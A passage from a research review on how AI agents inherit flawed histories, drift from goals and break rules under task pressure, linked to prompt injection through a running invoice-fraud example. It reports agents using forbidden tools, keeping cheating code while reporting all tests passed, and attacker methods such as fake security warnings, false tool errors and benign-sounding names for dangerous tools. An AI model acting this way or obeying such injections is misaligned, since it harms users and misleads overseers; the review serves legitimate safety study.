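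A ready-made history might also commit agents to a plan less strongly than work they have done themselves. In an exploratory test, Xiao and Yu let agents run their own searches but rigged the first five result pages to lead towards the dead end. Opus 5 then switched in 85% of the runs that reached an unrigged search, the same rate as with the ready-made history. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was also 85%, but 41% of its runs ended before reaching an unrigged search. The test had no version with five irrelevant result pages, so the effect of the agents' own searching remains unknown.

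Asking models to state an initial hypothesis before searching also had little effect in Xiao and Yu's tests. Accuracy changed by less than 10 points in either direction, and only one model showed a detectable difference. A wrong suggestion from the user harmed some models' accuracy much more. When a user named the wrong person and asked the model to check, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mainly because its searches found less of the evidence for the right answer. Opus 5 was unaffected. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the models' own guesses were about fictional people and weren't always wrong, but they suggest that some models are influenced more by what the user believes than by their own earlier statements.

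Claude Fable 5's safety filters block made-up tool histories, so Xiao and Yu couldn't include the model in their main dead-end test. If other developers add similar filters, outside researchers will find it harder to run tests that give a model a made-up history.

### Repeating earlier errors

Earlier mistakes can also hold an agent back when it isn't committed to a plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right.

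If a model had a fixed probability $p$ of getting each step right, it would complete $t$ steps without an error with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, it would have an even chance of getting through 69 steps:

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69$$

But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so carrying a wrong total forward doesn't fully explain the drop.

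To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate after a long, error-free history, but errors still affected them. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from models' basic training to continue a text in the most likely way, since another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a run of wrong answers.

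Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, which may explain why the errors did no harm. Ignoring earlier answers works better for keeping a running total than for an agent's task, where the model often has to use its earlier results.

A model can recognise an error and still be misled by it. In *Contextual Drag*, a 2026 paper on errors in a model's context, some models judged a draft solution to a number puzzle before trying to solve the puzzle themselves. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than it did without a draft, even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they did without a draft.

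*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open models answered difficult science questions, more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake that the user or the assistant had already made in the conversation. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, including wrong ones. The 75% figure should be compared with chance, however. If a question has three wrong options and one has already come up, a random wrong answer will repeat it a third of the time, and repeats will be more frequent if several have come up.

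These results fit the last section's preferred explanation for the foot-in-the-door effect, that models follow nearby examples. They don't show any special commitment to the model's own work. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) instead looks for early commitment inside the model, by measuring how similar its internal states are at the same step of repeated runs. Similar states may show that the model has settled on one reading of the task, but it may have done so because that reading is correct.

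### Measuring goal drift

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal it was given. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told the agent in the system prompt either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal, so money spent on one goal could not be spent on the other.

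The agent also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal. For example, a fund told to cut emissions might hear from a pension trustee about a shortfall. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change the agent's goal. Once the agent began to drift, it received articles praising the new strategy.

Arike and colleagues compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its only goal, and that it should ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction,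 since a real fund manager wouldn't normally consider only profit.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with newer models and a simpler score:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{aligned budget}_t - \text{misaligned budget}_t}{\text{total budget}_t}$$

An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3. If all the money is invested, the score is the share in the wrong stocks. Uninvested cash counts as half wrong, so an agent with 50% in the right stocks, 30% in the wrong ones and 20% in cash scores 0.4. Unlike the earlier score, which added up investments over time, this one describes the current portfolio. An agent can bring it back to zero, but only by selling any wrong stocks it holds.

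Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while all the newer models showed almost no drift. In one run, GPT-4o-mini identified the stock with the highest expected growth, mentioned criticism of the company and bought a greener stock instead. Qwen3-235B acknowledged similar criticism but kept pursuing profit. The newer models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The newer models also had an especially explicit prompt, so the result doesn't show how well they would keep to a loosely worded goal.

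### Taking over from a model that has drifted

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. They presented the earlier messages as the new model's own and continued the pressure for another ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted before, now moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

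This is a large change in behaviour, but the history changed several things at once. The new model inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, so its drift score was high before it made any choices. It also inherited the messages praising GPT-4o-mini's strategy. In one run, Qwen3-235B mentioned the fund's "positive recognition" for its sustainable investments, so it may have been responding to the praise more than to the earlier choices attributed to it. All the takeovers continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, and a different history might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

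In a second version, the system prompt itself told the agent to minimise emissions until the fund reached a target, then switch to maximising profits. Most of the newer models correctly identified when to switch, but some left the old investments in place. Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and named two poor performers as "prime candidates for sale". But it then wrote that it had no explicit orders to sell, and invested only the new money.

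Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, including existing investments. It looks more like reluctance to undo earlier actions than attachment to the old goal. Arike and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier models, where failing to sell the wrong stocks was a bigger problem than buying more of them. Unclear instructions explain much of the problem for GPT-5-mini. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, it consistently reached the right portfolio only when a line in the prompt said that existing investments counted towards the budget. That line made little difference for the other models.

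Arike and colleagues had already investigated why a long history causes drift. They first replaced the agent's early work with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a unit of text). The agent drifted much less, so distance from the system prompt couldn't be the main reason. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence. Drift increased with the number of these replies, as one would expect if models copy the pattern of earlier turns. However, an agent that copied the meaningless sentence couldn't buy or sell anything, so this test measures loss of the ability to act as well as loss of the goal.

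A good history can also reduce drift. GPT-4o-mini drifted less when it continued work by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, though most of these differences weren't statistically significant. This is little evidence against the idea that agents are especially loyal to their own work, because both histories appeared as the agent's own and it probably couldn't tell which one it had written.

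*The Handoff Tax* (2026) separates a model's history from the state of its work in coding tasks. When a cheaper model took over from a stronger one, the results were better than when the cheaper model worked alone. Deleting the stronger model's history while keeping its code changes made the results worse, so the history itself was useful. A similar test of goal drift could give the new model GPT-4o-mini's portfolio without its messages, or its messages with a clean portfolio.

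### Inherited misconduct in newer models

The most recent evidence on takeovers concerns cheating, not goal drift. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes tests in which a model takes over a session where an earlier model misbehaved. To pass, the new model has to find and fix the problems, tell its team and be truthful about the work. Frontier models passed 81% of these takeovers, but 97% of the same tasks when they started the work themselves.

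Most of the failures were in coding. The models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat. In many cases the model had noticed the cheat and called it wrong, but left it in. In one task with a faulty test, Claude Opus 5.5 kept the cheating line of code and reported that all tests had passed, while GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the test failing. In a similar task where the earlier model had altered the test, Astra left the change in place and Opus reversed it.

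A model starting from scratch only has to avoid cheating, while one taking over also has to find the existing cheat and repair it. Because the second task is harder, the gap between 97% and 81% doesn't measure the history's influence alone. Still, as with the unsold stocks, models often identified what was wrong and then failed to fix it.

This matters for prompt injection because some products switch models mid-task to save money. If a cheaper model follows an injected instruction and a stronger one then takes over, the stronger model inherits the results and a trajectory in which following the instruction appears normal. It might continue in the same direction even though it would have rejected the instruction if it had been running from the start. None of these studies tested that case.

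### Changing the goal behind the agent's back

Unlike the takeover experiments, which used another model's work, Menon and colleagues' goal-reversal test had the agent continue its own. An agent spent 15 steps maximising profits, and the researchers then changed the goal in its original system prompt to minimising emissions, without sending a message to announce the change. The same model continued for ten more steps, now with outside pressure in favour of profits.

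Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, and Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on also did so in most runs. In one run, it said it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks.

Of all the goal-drift experiments, this one comes closest to showing plan commitment, because the agents had done the earlier work themselves and continuing it went against their current instructions. Menon and colleagues designed it partly to test whether models are more influenced by their own messages than by another model's. But it had no version in which the same 15 steps came from a different model, so it can't answer that question. The pressure towards profits in the second phase may also have helped keep some agents on the old goal.

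The silent edit was also unusual, because users who change their minds normally say so, which makes the change much easier to notice. Here the agent saw a trajectory in which it had apparently disobeyed its instructions from the beginning without anyone objecting. It might have missed the new goal, or taken its long record of profit-seeking as a sign of what its employer really wanted.

Menon and colleagues found that models that respect the instruction hierarchy are not always the best at keeping to a goal in the system prompt. They set a profit goal in the system prompt, then added a user message that asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run and were also the most resistant to drift in the takeover under pressure. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt next most often, but it drifted easily after a takeover. The Gemini models usually obeyed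 the user, yet had no trouble adopting a new system goal in the reversal test.

There are too few models here to rule out some connection between the two abilities, but the results show that a model can pass a direct test of the hierarchy and still drift. The hierarchy test gives the model two conflicting instructions at the start. After a takeover, the model still has only one instruction, and the competing influence is a long series of examples.

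### When the other goal seems better

Menon and colleagues repeated their main experiments in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The pressure, which included reports of patients dying in the queue, favoured treating the most seriously ill first. The drift score was the number of pairs with an uninsured patient ahead of an insured one, divided by the maximum possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, the maximum is four. If one uninsured patient is first and the other is last, two pairs are in the wrong order and the score is 0.5.

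Taking over from GPT-4o-mini had much less effect here. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. In the version with two successive goals, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Old mistakes may also disappear more easily. Doctors keep seeing patients, so the inherited queue soon turns over, whereas unwanted stocks stay in a portfolio until the agent sells them.

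The word "drift" is awkward here because the agent counts as drifting when it puts a dying patient ahead of an insured one with a minor complaint, which many people would want it to do. High persistence is good for the user only if the goal is acceptable, and a low drift score doesn't show whether it is.

How readily an agent abandons an instruction also depends on the alternative. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The agents readily gave up instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up either of those values. Violations of the system prompt tended to increase over time, especially under pressure. Arike and colleagues similarly found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, and less well when they were blunt demands.

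An attacker could exploit this by inventing a security problem to persuade the agent to ignore a legitimate instruction. Some of the pressure on the coding agents came from comments in the code, which anyone with permission to change the code could write. In the Brightwell case, the attacker could write in the added line that the account ending in 1220 has been compromised and that payments must go to the one ending in 7731 to protect the customer. An agent that gives weight to security has more reason to act on this warning than on a bare request to change the account, and if the warning were true, refusing to pay into the old account would be the right response.

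## Deadlines, obstacles and other task pressure

A fake security warning can give an agent a reason to ignore its instructions, but an agent struggling to finish a task may find its own reasons without an attacker. In several experiments, agents broke rules more often when someone pressed them to finish and the permitted ways of finishing were blocked, although some models' behavior hardly changed. No published experiment appears to have tested PRESSURE, the further claim that difficulty finishing a task makes an agent more likely to obey a stranger.

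### Real obstacles and claimed ones

Jiang and Tang trace task pressure to scarce resources, friction in the environment and social pressure from users. They also count unauthorised shortcuts as social pressure, though these make breaking a rule more tempting rather than making the task harder.

Some pressure comes from the task itself, and some comes from what people tell the agent. If the supplier database times out five times, the Brightwell agent can see this in its own tool results, but if the bookkeeper writes that deliveries will stop at noon, it has only the bookkeeper's word. The bookkeeper may be right, but the difference matters for security because anyone whose text reaches the agent can assert a deadline, while causing a real failure normally takes some control over a tool.

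Jiang and Tang argue that the pressure they study arises during the task rather than from the wording of a prompt. One of their experiments creates pressure this way, by lengthening travel-planning tasks to more than 50 steps or making the tools return random errors and partial results. Both changes lowered the share of constraints that the finished plans met, especially constraints set by the user, such as a budget. But an agent may exceed a budget because it has lost track of it or never received the full prices, so this result doesn't show that agents chose to break a rule. The experiments that do show such a choice rely mostly on asserted pressure.

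### A permitted tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a permitted tool that always returns an error and a forbidden tool that always works. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources without permission). Each scenario is paired with each of six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. The dangerous tools are all simulated.

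The agent receives a role and a task, and collects the information it needs before choosing a tool. Its system prompt names the forbidden tool and describes the harm that using it would cause. When the agent calls the permitted tool, the error message attributes the failure to the software behind the tool, so the agent has no reason to keep correcting its call.

The agent then receives twelve messages urging it to finish, each stronger than the last. The first are automated notifications, and the last come from senior executives or board members. In the time version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The other versions use financial losses, shortages of computing resources, threats to restrict or replace the agent, offers of more influence, and hints that nobody is checking what it does. The last two are incentives that could tempt an agent even on an easy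 task, so they fit the definition of task pressure poorly.

The agent gets up to 12 turns after the original request and after each message, or 156 in all. A run ends as soon as the agent calls the forbidden tool, and the score is the percentage of runs in which it does so. The table gives scores for six of the twelve models.

| Model | No pressure messages | With pressure messages | With messages and a harmless tool name |
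|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Every model used the forbidden tool more often with the messages than without them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 used it at almost the same rate without the messages, but their rates were 66 percentage points apart with them, so a test without pressure can miss a large difference between models. Ignorance of the rule wasn't the cause, since the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time when Sehwag and colleagues asked them directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool.

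However, the messages also gave agents more chances to break the rule. The score without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the score with pressure accumulates over 13 rounds. If GPT-4o had a fixed 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in each round, independently of the others, it would use it at some point in about 47% of runs:

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{13} \approx 0.47$$

That is almost exactly its score under pressure. The same calculation gives a figure at least as high as the observed score for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 77.8% against a calculated 39%. The calculation exaggerates the effect of repetition, because a model that has refused once will probably refuse again in the same scenario. The messages therefore probably had some effect on other models too, but measuring it would take a control with twelve neutral reminders.

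Sehwag and colleagues point out that many forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, including more than 90% of those by GPT-4o. A neutral reminder might also have prompted these calls, especially with GPT-4o, which gave up in about half of all rounds and started again only when the next message arrived. In runs where agents used the forbidden tool, they did so after two or three messages on average, so a one-hour deadline or an order from the board was rarely needed.

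The permitted tool also failed in the runs without messages, so those runs involved task pressure too. PropensityBench therefore shows what happens when people pressure an agent that is already stuck. To show the effect of the obstacle itself, it would also need runs in which the permitted tool works.

Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name made a large difference to the models that had seemed safest. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". Such changes raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool did the same thing and the system prompt still warned against using it. Much of o4-mini's earlier avoidance of the tool must have depended on the alarming name. This is a security problem because an attacker who supplies a tool can also choose its name.

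### Rules against results

Jiang and Tang adapted 1,000 cases from benchmarks for travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and added some medical scenarios. They introduced strict rules that conflicted with what the user wanted. In one case, the user has to reach Tokyo by 09:00, the rules forbid flying, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The agent refused to book a flight when there was no urgency, but when the user stressed the urgency, it tried the trains, decided that arriving on time came first and booked a flight "as an exception".

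They measure rule adherence as the share of applicable rules the agent satisfies at each step, averaged over the steps. Under high pressure, adherence fell from 0.711 to 0.545 for GPT-4o and from 0.692 to 0.468 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these violations may be defensible. In one medical case, a colleague at a snowbound research station is dying of sepsis, the only doctor is unconscious, and the agent unlocks a drug cabinet without the doctor's identification. The low-pressure example printed beside it concerns a child with a fever, so the two cases differ in much more than urgency.

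GPT-4o also reached its goal more often under pressure, with its success rate rising from 0.609 to 0.690. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents break rules to get results. Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern, but its success rate rose by only 0.019. The other three models did worse on both measures, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose adherence fell the most. The success rate also counts a well-explained refusal of an impossible task as a success, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's gain came from breaking rules.

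Jiang and Tang also argue that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most adherence in absolute terms and wrote the most elaborate justifications. But these models also started with higher adherence. GPT-4o lost 23% of its original adherence, about the same as Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, which lost 24%.

They then tested three remedies. Safety prompting repeats the rules prominently in the system prompt. Self-reflection has the agent check its plan for violations before acting. Pressure isolation uses two calls to the model. The first strips emotional language from the user's messages and condenses tool errors into a short account of the situation, and the second plans from that account alone. The table shows rule adherence, and all columns except the first are for high pressure.

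| Model | No remedy, low pressure | No remedy | Safety prompting | Self-reflection | Pressure isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.529 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | not tested | not tested | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.409 | 0.334 | 0.354 |

Jiang and Tang say that self-reflection made GPT-4o's behaviour worse. The evidence is a drop of 0.016, for which they give no margin of error. Suppose each condition covered all 1,000 cases and scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, a plausible value on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.013:

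$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{1000} + \frac{0.3^2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

A drop of 0.016 could then easily be chance. A case-by-case comparison of the two conditions might give a more precise answer, but Jiang and Tang don't report one. Qwen3-32B did very slightly better with self-reflection. The results show no clear benefit or harm from reflection.

The same caution applies to pressure isolation, which raised GPT-4o's adherence by the same 0.016. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 0.090 is much more convincing. For Qwen3-32B, isolation cut the fall in adherence from 0.130 to 0.047, but about two thirds of that reduction came about because isolation lowered adherence under *low* pressure. Safety prompting helped Qwen3-32B more than isolation did. A fourth remedy, in which a separate checker reviews the plan before the agent carries it out, improved results by only 3.2% in a preliminary test.

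None of these tests included an attacker, and isolation might not help much against one. The first call would probably remove a plea to hurry from the Brightwell invoice, but it could still pass on the false account number as a fact.

Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, a follow-up paper, reprint the same results and add a formula:

$$P_t = \sigma\left(\frac{W_t}{r_t} \times M_t\right)$$

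Here $P_t$ is the pressure at step $t$, $W_t$ is the work still needed, $r_t$ is the resources left, $M_t$ is a multiplier for social pressure and $\sigma$ is the model's sensitivity. An agent breaks a rule when the pressure exceeds the weight it gives to that rule. The paper presents the formula as conceptual and doesn't measure its terms.

They infer from the formula that pressure rises without limit as resources run out, even when nothing goes wrong. That doesn't follow, because the remaining work shrinks too. An agent with 10 steps of work and 20 steps left has a ratio of 0.5, and still does when it has one step of work and two steps left. A more useful implication is that urgency should matter more when resources are scarce, because the formula multiplies the two. Researchers could test this by varying the deadline and the step limit separately.

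### Newer models and ordinary work

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models, most of them from 2026, in simulated workplaces. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent can't complete the user's request without breaking a rule that the user can't waive, such as a requirement for two signatures on a payment. The people who could approve an exception are away, and the agent can't contact anyone. To follow the rule, it has to do part of the job and report back.

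Lee and colleagues ran each task with and without pressure to continue. The pressure consisted of standing instructions to finish the work, a sentence in the request telling the agent not to stop until the work was done, and up to six automatic messages that sent the agent back to work when it stopped early. When the rule was in an internal document, the pressure raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% on average. When the user had stated the rule, violations rose from 4.7% to 8.5%. Under pressure, violations of the document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

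Unlike PropensityBench, this experiment controls for the extra chances an agent gets to commit violations under pressure. In one version, the software restarted the agent with a message that was labeled as automatic and didn't tell it to continue. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations didn't differ significantly from those without pressure. In the main test, half of the violations that occurred only under pressure came before any restart. Extra chances therefore explain little of the effect, and the instruction to finish explains much more.

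Agents usually wrote down the rule they were about to break, doing so in 87 of 98 sampled runs where they violated a document rule only under pressure. They most often got around a rule by using an emergency option meant for other situations. Gemma 4 12B, for instance, wrote that one payment method was only for re-sending money a bank had returned, then used it for a grant payment that lacked a second signature. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so these rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

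Like *PropensityBench*, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found wide variation and a gap between judgement and behaviour. It put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets, and violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%. Some models later judged their own actions to be unethical.

Much milder pressure can also matter. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, had a DeepSeek model send investment updates for a fictional Hong Kong firm, which could lawfully contact only certain clients. A manager sent six messages asking it to reach more people, none of which gave it permission to go beyond those clients. The agent contacted people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when its system prompt stated the limits, and in 13 of 15 when it didn't. (The abstract gives the first figure as two, which matches a version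 with three messages.)

When the limits were stated, the agent widened its audience in four of 15 runs with pressure and none of ten without, a difference that could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). Voroshilov didn't test unstated limits without pressure, so the 13 violations are better evidence for writing the limits down than for an effect of pressure. The manager's messages had a clearer effect on what the agent looked up. With the limits stated, it searched for ineligible people in all 15 pressured runs, though it usually didn't widen its audience.

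### Signals inside the model

*Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a signal in a model's internal activity for a task going badly. On tests that were impossible to pass, damping this signal reduced cheating from 97% to 39%. Damping a signal for desperation reduced cheating to 64%, and a random change had no effect. But damping a signal for nostalgia also reduced it, to 83%, so part of the reduction may come from interfering with the model's emotional signals in general.

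*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) questions whether such signals represent emotions. In Claude Mythos Preview, the desperation signal was high when the model had no way forward and fell when it found one, even if that way was a cheat. A signal that only tracked whether the task was blocked would behave the same way. The case for PRESSURE does not depend on which account is right, because both allow a blocked task to change what the model does next.

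### Could the agent simply decline?

PropensityBench, Unfinished-Bench and some of Jiang and Tang's scenarios leave agents no permitted way to finish the task. One could object that these tests are traps, because in ordinary work an agent could often ask the user, wait for a reply or find another tool.

The usual reply, that the agent can decline, works well for Jiang and Tang's impossible tasks, where a justified refusal counts as success, and for Unfinished-Bench, where an agent can follow the rule by stopping and reporting. Impossibility alone also can't explain why the same agent breaks more rules when someone adds pressure.

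The reply is weaker for PropensityBench, because an agent that declines gets another, stronger message and must keep declining for all 13 rounds to avoid a violation. GPT-4o declined more often than any other model but still used the forbidden tool in 46% of runs. In practice, a user would often accept the first refusal or change the task.

The objection does show that these scores don't estimate how often agents break rules at work, since that also depends on how often they reach a dead end. But dead ends also occur outside benchmarks. Lee and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI reported in August 2026, in which agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve.

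### From broken rules to a stranger's instructions

An agent that breaks a rule to finish a task is still trying to do what its user asked, while an agent that obeys an attacker may be working against its user. Evidence that agents break rules under pressure is therefore only weak evidence that pressure makes them obey attackers. Pressure could even protect the user. For example, a Brightwell agent hurrying to pay an invoice by noon might ignore a request to change the bank password because complying would only cause delay. In Unfinished-Bench, pressure made agents less likely to obey text in documents when that text interfered with their task.

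The danger is probably greatest when the attacker appears to offer a way to finish the task. The closest evidence comes from *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Xu and Wu replayed tasks up to a particular tool call, made the call fail and varied the error message. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

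When a login had expired and the error message gave only the cause, agents completed 82% of tasks, usually by logging in again. When the message also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which they couldn't run, they completed only 45%. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate fell from 75% to 6%. When the mistake was visible in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, the wording of the message made almost no difference. Agents seem to rely on an error message for a solution mainly when they can't see the problem themselves.

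An attacker could exploit this by writing the error message. But the messages that Xu and Wu tested imitated honest advice from developers. Xu and Wu also never put the same advice in the result of a successful call, so their experiment can't show that failure made agents more obedient. Obedience also wasn't always dangerous. In most of the runs where GPT-6 Astra stopped after reading about the terminal command, it left the repair to the user, which would be a safe response to an attack.

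Security researchers have described attacks that imitate failure. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes a "false error" attack, in which a malicious tool returns a made-up error containing the attacker's instructions. *VIGIL* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an account balance. The tool reports that the system has crashed and that a small transfer to another account is needed to prevent data loss. If the agent makes the transfer, we can't tell whether it would have obeyed the same instruction without the supposed emergency.

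The urgent injections in Rashidi's tests and the scarcity appeals in the persuasion studies by Meincke and colleagues also don't show how task pressure affects an agent's susceptibility to manipulation, because the pressure was part of the persuasive message. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) discusses both setbacks and planted instructions as problems for agents that run errands, but doesn't test how one affects the other.

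A direct test would combine the two in the four conditions described for the Brightwell case, with and without pressure and with and without the attacker's line. The extra effect of pressure on the attack would be:

$$\Delta = (A_{\text{pressure}} - E_{\text{pressure}}) - (A_{\text{calm}} - E_{\text{calm}})$$

Here $A$ is how often the agent does what the attacker wants when the attacker's line is present, and $E$ is how often it does so by mistake when the line is absent. Suppose the agent pays the wrong account in 30% of pressured runs with the line and 4% without it, compared with 18% and 2% in calm runs. Then $\Delta$ is 26 − 16, or 10 percentage points. The line should contain no urgent language, so that all the pressure comes from the user or the task.

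The experiment should also compare lines that offer the agent a way to finish its task with lines that don't. A false account number gives the agent a way to pay the invoice, a request for a gift to a staff fund does nothing for the task, and an instruction to get an outside form approved first would delay it. If pressure makes agents careless, all three should succeed more often. If it makes them take any way to finish, the false account number's success rate should rise the most, and the delaying instruction should succeed less often than it does without pressure.

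The type of obstacle also affects how to interpret the result. If the supplier database fails, the false account number may be the only one the agent has, whereas a ledger failure makes the job harder but still lets the agent look up the right account. If the attack also worked better when the ledger failed, missing information couldn't explain it, and the evidence for PRESSURE would be much stronger.

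## Restating the original instruction during a task

Re-grounding means repeating the original instruction in an agent's immediate context during a task, on a schedule or before important actions. It should help if an agent goes wrong because its user's request is far back in a long trajectory. Anyone who runs an agent can add it, because it needs no access to the model's internals. In experiments without an attacker, reminders usually reduced drift but didn't eliminate it. There is much less evidence about attacks, and re-grounding probably helps least against injections that fit the task.

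### What to restate, and when

The simplest reminder repeats the user's goal. A fuller one adds constraints, such as "use the account on file", but it can include only those that someone has already stated. Menon and colleagues advise developers to write every relevant constraint into the system prompt, because agents may drift where the prompt is ambiguous.

A reminder can also address a particular lapse, such as an error message that the agent ignored. *OPRD* (2026) describes training coding agents with both kinds of reminder. A "global" reminder, drawn from the final test results, stays visible for the whole task, while a "turn-local" one points out feedback that the agent missed at one step. Only a teacher model sees these reminders, and the agent learns to act as if it had seen them too.

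*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that stop following instructions still present in their system prompt, such as one that declares its work finished with half its list left to do. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would use tokens on instructions the agent doesn't need at that moment, so the system described in the paper instead inserts a short reminder suited to the situation, such as recovering from an error.

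The source of the reminder affects security. The software can store the user's exact words outside the trajectory and repeat them, or it can take the reminder from the agent's own plan or summary. A summary may have dropped a limit the user set, and if an attacker has injected a step into the plan, the reminder would present that step as part of the original task.

A reminder can come at fixed intervals, after the agent reads untrusted content, or before an action it can't undo, such as a payment. It is also useful after an interruption. *AndroidReality* (2026) describes a phone agent told to set the screen brightness to maximum. When a message notification appeared, the agent dismissed it, landed on the home screen, and reported success without having changed the brightness. In another run, an added check compared the screen with the goal after the interruption, and the agent went back and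 finished the task.

The software can also require the agent to explain how its next step follows from the instruction. This makes the agent compare the two, which it might not do otherwise, but it can still write a plausible explanation for a wrong step. The main experiments on reminders didn't include this requirement, so its value is unknown.

### Measuring drift against a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured drift by comparing a model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

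$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t(y)$ and $p_t(y)$ are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1, respectively, assign to the text $y$ at turn $t$. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. If the tested model assigns 0.9 to "cancel" and 0.1 to "exchange", and GPT-4.1 assigns 0.1 to "cancel" and 0.9 to "exchange", the divergence is about 1.76.

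In their main experiment, Dongre and colleagues tested three open models from 2024 by having them play customers with a goal in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. A different model played the agent serving them. The researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the customer's goal and character.

| Model | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Rating without reminders | Rating with reminders |
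|---|---|---|---|---|
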